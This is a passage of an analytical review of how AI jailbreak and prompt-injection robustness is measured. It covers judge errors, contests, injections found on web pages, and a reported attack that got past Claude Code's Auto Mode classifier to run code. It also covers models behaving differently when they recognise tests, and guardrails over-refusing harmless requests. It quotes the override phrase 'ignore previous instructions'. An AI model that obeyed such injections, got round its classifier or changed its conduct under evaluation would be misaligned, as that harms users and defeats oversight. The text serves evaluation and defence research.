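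Accuracy can hide a judge's mistakes. The second set had 330 answers, and people labeled 73 of them as successful attacks. The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's other figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge labeled about 85 attacks successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. It would have reported an attack success rate of 26%, fairly close to the 22% from human labels, because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

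False successes add up when a tester makes many attempts per request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 5.8% of its answers as harmful, independently each time. The measured success rate would be 45% with ten attempts per request and 99.7% with 100. An error rate of 0.7% would produce a measured success rate of about 50% after 100 attempts, the same rate Nguyen and colleagues measured for Llama 2. They also checked the answers themselves and estimated the rate at about 42%, so most of those successes were probably real, although they describe this check as informal and subjective.

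The choice of judge can also favor a particular defense. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense can score almost perfectly if its output filter resembles the judge, because the filter blocks just the answers that the judge would count as harmful. Harmful answers that the judge misses may still get through.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be unacceptable in medicine, but they found that similar comparisons are common in work on jailbreaks.

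In one published comparison, a method that varies the sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, but the first method was allowed 392 answers per request and GCG only one. A request with a 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective. An attack that makes many attempts should be compared with the plain request sent the same number of times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. A large study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on that model, with about 50 attempts each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies' judges were not identical, but much of those attacks' success may have come from asking repeatedly.

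The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate for single answers, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two models are equally safe, with attacks truly succeeding 50% of the time on each. On the first, the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. On the second, it accepts 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The first model therefore looks 14 points safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

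A tester who knows the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) for each model can correct the measured attack success rate (ASR) by calculating (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% in both cases. Measuring these rates requires people to label a sample of answers from each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure judge errors separately for each model.

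The requests may also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that the large study had presented as forbidden by OpenAI's rules. Only one clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that an attack defeated a safeguard, because the model may have been right to answer.

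### Noise at each stage

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that arise in choosing requests, running the attack and judging the responses. Commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers test as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks were tested on different samples of 150 requests each, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between their success rates could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same requests usually narrows this margin.

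At the attack stage, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the conversation format, the symbols the attack could use, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling invisible space characters reduced the success rate by 28%. Such an error is hard to notice and makes the model look more robust than it is.

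Beyer and colleagues had the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges score more than five million answers. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. Both judges had agreed well with people in Souly and colleagues' test, so good average agreement with people does not guarantee that two judges will agree with each other on a new attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense.

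Small studies can still be informative. Attacks on language models take a lot of computing power, which can limit how many requests a study tests, but a small test is enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 requests, for example, the true success rate for similar requests is probably above 93%, provided the judge scored the responses correctly.

### Guardrails and the models behind them

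Many systems put a guardrail, a separate filter, in front of the model. Both the guardrail and the model can refuse harmful requests, but papers usually credit all the refusals to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. When the guardrail blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the request never reaches the model, so a tester who has saved the answers can count each kind exactly.

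One experiment tested a single guardrail on two models, with 100 harmful requests in each setting. The settings used the same requests, models and judge but varied what the guardrail could read.

| What the guardrail could read | Refusals by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part of the input without the harmful request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
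| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two settings can occur in real use, because an attacker does not hand over the undisguised version of a request. But testing software often stores both versions, and a tester can pass the wrong one to the defense by mistake. In the third setting, the guardrail appeared to lower attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, but it lowered it by only 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent. For another defense, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 points to 3, and the remaining 3 points could have been due to chance.

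The model might have refused some of the requests its guardrail blocked, so the guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. Measuring what the guardrail adds requires running the model without it. The share does matter to someone who wants to use the same guardrail with a different model. In one comparison, a system with one guardrail refused all 100 harmful requests, and a system with another refused 91. The first guardrail blocked 99 of the requests itself, and the second blocked none. The second guardrail would not have protected a less cautious model against those requests.

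A system can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so testers must also report how often it refuses harmless requests. In Zhang and colleagues' results for plainly written text, one guardrail blocked all 100 harmful requests, but it also blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Another blocked 81 harmful requests, 10 suspicious-looking ones and 1 ordinary one. Many companies would prefer the second guardrail despite its lower safety score. In a larger comparison of models and defenses, the setup with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

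Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defenses consistently report refusals of harmless requests, although this test takes little compute because each request needs only one answer. They recommend testing with requests that sound dangerous but clearly aren't, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Requests that could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose are less useful, because developers may reasonably disagree about whether to answer them.

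### Single questions and whole conversations

Most benchmarks score a model's reply to a single message, but a real attacker can keep talking after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco report, compared single-turn attacks with multi-turn ones, which unfold over a conversation, on 15 closed models from five companies. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single-turn attacks and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The two tests also ranked the models differently.

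Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists attack success rates by model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% in the single-turn test to 73% in the multi-turn test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's Claude models also started in the low single digits and reached 11% to 16%. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in the multi-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model, about 8%, despite a fairly high single-turn rate. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn rate from 88%, so evaluators need to report a model's settings as well as its name.

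The Nova results suggest that the single-turn and multi-turn tests differ in more than conversation length. A multi-turn attacker could open with the best single-turn prompt and continue only if it failed, so this kind of test should succeed at least as often. A lower multi-turn success rate means that the two tests used different requests or techniques, or that the multi-turn attacks missed prompts that would have worked. The results cannot show how much of the difference comes from adapting to the model's replies and how much from having more chances.

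Cisco sells security products and benefits if customers worry about unprotected models, but its report includes results that go against its main message, such as those for Nova. Its practical advice is also modest. The report recommends that developers publish success rates by type of attack, and it suggests a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to more than half of the models tested.

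### Flaws in published work

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, measured how common nine pitfalls are in research on language models and security. They include test data that leaks into training, labels that a language model produced and no one checked, and conclusions about one model drawn from results on another. Fifteen researchers reviewed all 72 papers on the subject that appeared at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases found.

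The most common pitfall was failing to say exactly which model was tested. It affected 73.6% of the papers fully and another 12.5% partly, and none of them discussed it. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" leaves out the version, which can affect the results. Evertz and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released within months of each other, and the success rates were 4.6% and 16.1%.

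Open models raise the same problem because people distribute compressed copies that store each number with fewer bits. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time on one 8-bit copy of CodeLlama 7B and 63% of the time on another from a different distributor. Other models varied much less, so the size of this effect is hard to predict.

Every paper had a flaw, but this is less serious than it sounds. Of the papers, 86% left out model details, which makes a result hard to repeat but does not make it wrong. Many of the papers used language models for other work, such as finding bugs in programs, and did not measure attack success. The papers on the safety of generative AI had about 20% of the nine pitfalls on average, or slightly fewer than two each. Unchecked labels from a language model, the pitfall closest to the judge errors described above, affected 15 of the 72 papers, and nine of those 15 discussed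 the problem.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a carefully scored test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models and newer material. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score in the first study was 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, and scores in the second ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 identified transcripts based on StrongREJECT's requests as tests at least 95% of the time. A model that recognizes a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it, but some evidence suggests that recognition affects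 behavior. Li and colleagues cite several sources, including Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a report on the model's testing), in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition and the model's safety-related behavior changed. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, its measured attack success rate will be too low, and if it complies because it treats the request as having no real consequences, the rate will be too high. A score on stock requests or other obviously artificial inputs is therefore weaker evidence about real use than the same score on inputs the model cannot tell from ordinary ones.

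## Evidence from deployed systems, competitions and practitioners

In nearly all of the attacks described so far, researchers worked in the laboratory, choosing the targets and writing the rules themselves. Evidence from products, public contests and the open web is scarcer and harder to interpret, but it bears more directly on how well robustness scores predict a system's resistance to real attackers.

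### The dispute over small perturbations

Most published robustness scores for images assume an attacker who can make only small changes to an image. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend its use. They argue that a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though passing does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

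The argument for the claim about failing models is that a real attacker usually has more freedom than the test allows. Someone who can replace a whole photograph can also change every pixel by 8/255, so they can use any adversarial example within the budget. But they have to find that example without a researcher's access to the model, and control the input precisely enough to deliver it. Someone uploading an image file has that control, but someone putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't, because distance, light and the camera all alter the pixels.

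In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had asked which real attackers are so limited. (Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.) They counted well over fifty recent papers that let the attacker make only a small change to a random test item. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The table gives their categories of attacker, with an example of each.

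| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given item | No compelling example |
| The content of a given item | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| The look of a genuine input | A disguise that fools face recognition without alarming the guards |
| A payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

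People who watch a pirated match will accept a picture that is cropped or filmed off a television screen. Spammers who put their text in an image draw the image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. The most common example in the papers on defenses was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

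Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a defense against small changes is worth having if it makes a sign classifier worse on unaltered signs. Similarly, in the fog test described earlier, three adversarially trained networks did far worse than an ordinary one.

A low score on a small-perturbation test is more worrying for a model that its developers seldom update than for one they update often. The test assumes that the defender builds a model once and then has to resist every later attack. The makers of a spam filter have a much easier task, because they see new spam every day and can retrain on it.

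These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gilmer and colleagues are asking what attackers do, while Carlini and colleagues are asking what a failed test implies about a model. Gilmer and colleagues describe their examples as sketches, and failing to think of an attacker does not prove that none exists. In 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* took a similar view to theirs. It found it still unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

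### Stickers on road signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks against cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One recognized only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

Wang and colleagues tested whether stickers could hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from cars. They rebuilt three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because none had public code. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the stickers to fool two public sign detectors and hoped the same stickers would also fool the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign made 30 tests, and they drove each one three times.

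| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, according to its original paper | Tests on cars that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 tests succeeded on all three drives and the other 28 failed on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average rate reported in the original papers was 51.6%. FTE had the highest published rate but never worked in these tests, although its developers had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

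Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, so the average is of limited use to the owner of any one car. An attacker who could try all six stickers would fail on four of the five combinations of car and sign, and succeed every time on the fifth. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to that car's manufacturer.

They think one reason for the failures is that many cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. A sticker has to fool such a car at every moment when it might detect the sign, because one correct reading is enough. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist has the opposite advantage and needs only one false reading. If each of n moments gives the attacker the same independent chance p, the chances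 of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, hiding a sign succeeds 35% of the time and showing a fake one succeeds almost always. If the chance is 50%, the figures are 0.1% and 99.9%. Real moments are not independent, since a sticker that works at 20 meters probably works at 19. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already detected, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model. The earlier papers had usually averaged success over video frames or distances, which is a poor measure of whether the car as a whole misses the sign.

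Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers, and the only car fooled by any sticker has it. Differences between the cars' software and the public detectors may matter more, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

The tests took place on sunny afternoons on a rooftop parking lot at 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The slow approach gave the cars extra chances to read the sign, so hiding attacks may do better on a real street, unless motion spoils the pattern. Each test also had only three drives, and an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023, but they count all sales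 of five brands, including one they did not test.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The two studies suggest that such attacks can work on some products, and that success on a research model is a poor predictor of which ones. They don't refute Carlini and colleagues, because nobody measured how the cars' own models respond to small perturbations. They give more support to Gilmer and colleagues, because the stickers were plainly visible, took expert work and mostly failed, while putting a bag over the sign would have hidden it from every car.

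### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that staff at security companies are better placed than most academics to say what attackers do, because those companies see attacks every day. The position paper draws on evidence from a deployed phishing detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes it as a collaboration between industry and academia whose members could not identify a single real attacker who had computed gradients.

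The same seems to hold for network intrusion detectors, which search computer traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons. Attackers have no access to the model's internals, and the companies that run these detectors don't let outsiders query them. The measurements that the detector uses also depend on one another, so attackers can't set each one freely, as they could with the pixels of an image. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack. It concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

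An attacker who lacks access to a model's gradients can still search for inputs that fool it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that attackers lack this access by describing an attack much like the token-swapping attack GCG, except that it picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best one. Such a search usually needs more attempts than one guided by gradients, so the number of queries a service allows, and whether anyone notices them, may matter more to its security than whether its gradients are secret.

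The lack of known cases is decent evidence that gradient attacks are uncommon, but a few skilled groups could still be using them unnoticed. A company's records include only the attacks it catches or hears about from victims, and even a file it catches rarely shows how the attacker made it. Gradient attacks may also have become easier to write. In 2023 they required some expertise, but AI agents can now do much of that work, as the *Claudini* experiments showed.

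Gradient attacks are still useful in testing because they are an efficient way to find out whether a weakness exists. How often criminals will exploit that weakness depends on money, access and easier alternatives, none of which robust accuracy measures.

### Public competitions

Contests fall between laboratory tests and real-world use because the organizers choose the targets and rules but don't control how people attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing a patient's records or making a forbidden purchase. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behavior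 it faced.

That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. By that measure, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct requests from the user succeeded 5.7% of the time. Participants chose which kind to try, and the two kinds did not cover the same scenarios, so the gap does not show that hiding an instruction makes it about five times as effective.

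The organizers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Most models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. These attacks had all worked on some model before, so the result applies to an attacker who already has a collection of proven prompts.

A second contest on the same platform had a stricter rule for success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and also gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest had 464 participants and covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

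Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if the response looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Both rates are close to those of the 2025 contest, but the models, rules and participants all differed, so the similarity doesn't show that agents' robustness stayed the same.

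Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But the rates are not an upper bound in another respect, because the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end. The participants had not run out of attacks, and a longer contest would probably have found more.

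Contestants are volunteers, and a few skilled ones produced a large share of the successful attacks. A model's score can therefore depend on whether those few worked on it, although the organizers hid the models' names and most models drew a similar number of participants. Prizes also affect which attacks people try. In their own contest, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest working prompt in each challenge, but a real attacker has no reason to care about length. Most models in the 2026 contest ran without extended reasoning, to be fair to models that lack it, so customers may use the same models in a setting that is more or less robust than the one tested.

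A per-attempt success rate also doesn't translate directly into risk, because an attacker can put one text on a web page that thousands of agents will read. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the risk depends heavily on how the successes are spread. If a text has an independent 0.5% chance of working on each agent, 10,000 visits produce about 50 successes. But if one text in 200 works and the rest never do, most attackers fail and a few succeed against nearly every agent that visits.

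### Prompt injections on the open web

Contests show what people can do when paid to try. To find out how website owners and attackers already use prompt injection, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Many came from tutorials and news articles about the subject, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, and found that 43% were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

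Most of them do not look like the work of criminals. In the main crawl, site operators had placed 81% of them, and less than 2% were in visitors' comments. Across all the sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common kind was an instruction to return random numbers. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

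The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. The success rate reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input included the page's structure. A summarizing model has no tools to misuse, so these rates do not measure how often an agent with access to files or email would cause harm.

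Google reported a similar scan in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Its staff searched a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, had a model sort the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, notes meant to keep AI readers away, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files. The malicious instructions were mostly crude, and some seemed to be experiments. Attackers had apparently not adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

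Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more useful targets. It did not publish the underlying counts, and the rise could easily be chance if they were as small as 50 and 66, rather than 500 and 660.

Both scans searched for stock phrases, which biased their results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind. Neither scan would count injections by a skilled attacker who avoided those phrases. The crawls also leave out pages behind a login, most social media, and private email and documents, which are obvious places to reach a company's agent. Neither study counted victims. The scans are good evidence that crude injections are already present on public pages and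 mostly harmless, but they provide very little evidence about careful attacks on chosen targets.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A recent example of the difference between a broad test and a targeted attack involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask the user to approve many of its actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models in Auto Mode.

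If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that remains compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With n = 720, this gives a bound of about 0.4%. But the 720 runs come from 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they don't count as 720 separate attacks. If a scenario that fails once always fails, the repeats add no information and n is only 72. The middle row of the table uses a standard correction for repeated measurements, which divides the 720 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5.

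| How alike the ten runs of a scenario are | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same result | 72 | 4.1% |

A test in which no attack succeeds cannot show which row is right, because the results look the same in all three cases. Every row also depends on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. Anthropic says in the article that Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that nobody adapted them to Opus 5 or to Auto Mode. Anthropic kept no access to the scenarios, so it could not have tuned its product to them.

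The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer and in 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. Against the latest Claude models, they succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of runs even without safeguards, or two of 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how much protection Auto Mode adds. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues could learn nothing about defenses on GPT-5 Mini from a fixed attack.

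Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, described an attack aimed at this product. An ordinary request to summarize a website led to the attacker's code running on the user's computer. He reported success rates of 60% to 80% and stressed that the sample was small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a developer's blog post, gives the counts for different versions as three out of five, three out of five and four out of five.

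Pooling the versions gives 10 successes in 15 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88%. The difference from the commissioned test is too large to attribute to chance. If the true rate were 4%, the probability of ten or more successes in 15 runs would be around 3 in 100 billion. The two tests sampled different attacks. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of attacks built for another model would work, while Rehberger showed that at least one attack built for this model works most of the time. His rate covers only the finished attack, excluding any earlier attempts he abandoned, so it does not show how hard such attacks are to find. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

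Anthropic's article also reported results worse than the 0.00%, and these are more consistent with what Rehberger found. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another study, the classifier allowed 116 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 11%.

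That study also gives a reason to use Auto Mode anyway. Paid human testers who saw the same commands stopped only 13.6% of them. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful on real projects. In practice, though, users approve 97% of permission requests. Auto Mode can be safer than a person who approves requests out of habit, even if someone who studies it can still get past it.

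Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company regards Auto Mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. The August article had also said Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

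All of these numbers also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17, and by the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection can't be solved once and then set aside. In late October, Anthropic announced that Auto Mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the figures in its article cover only Claude Code.
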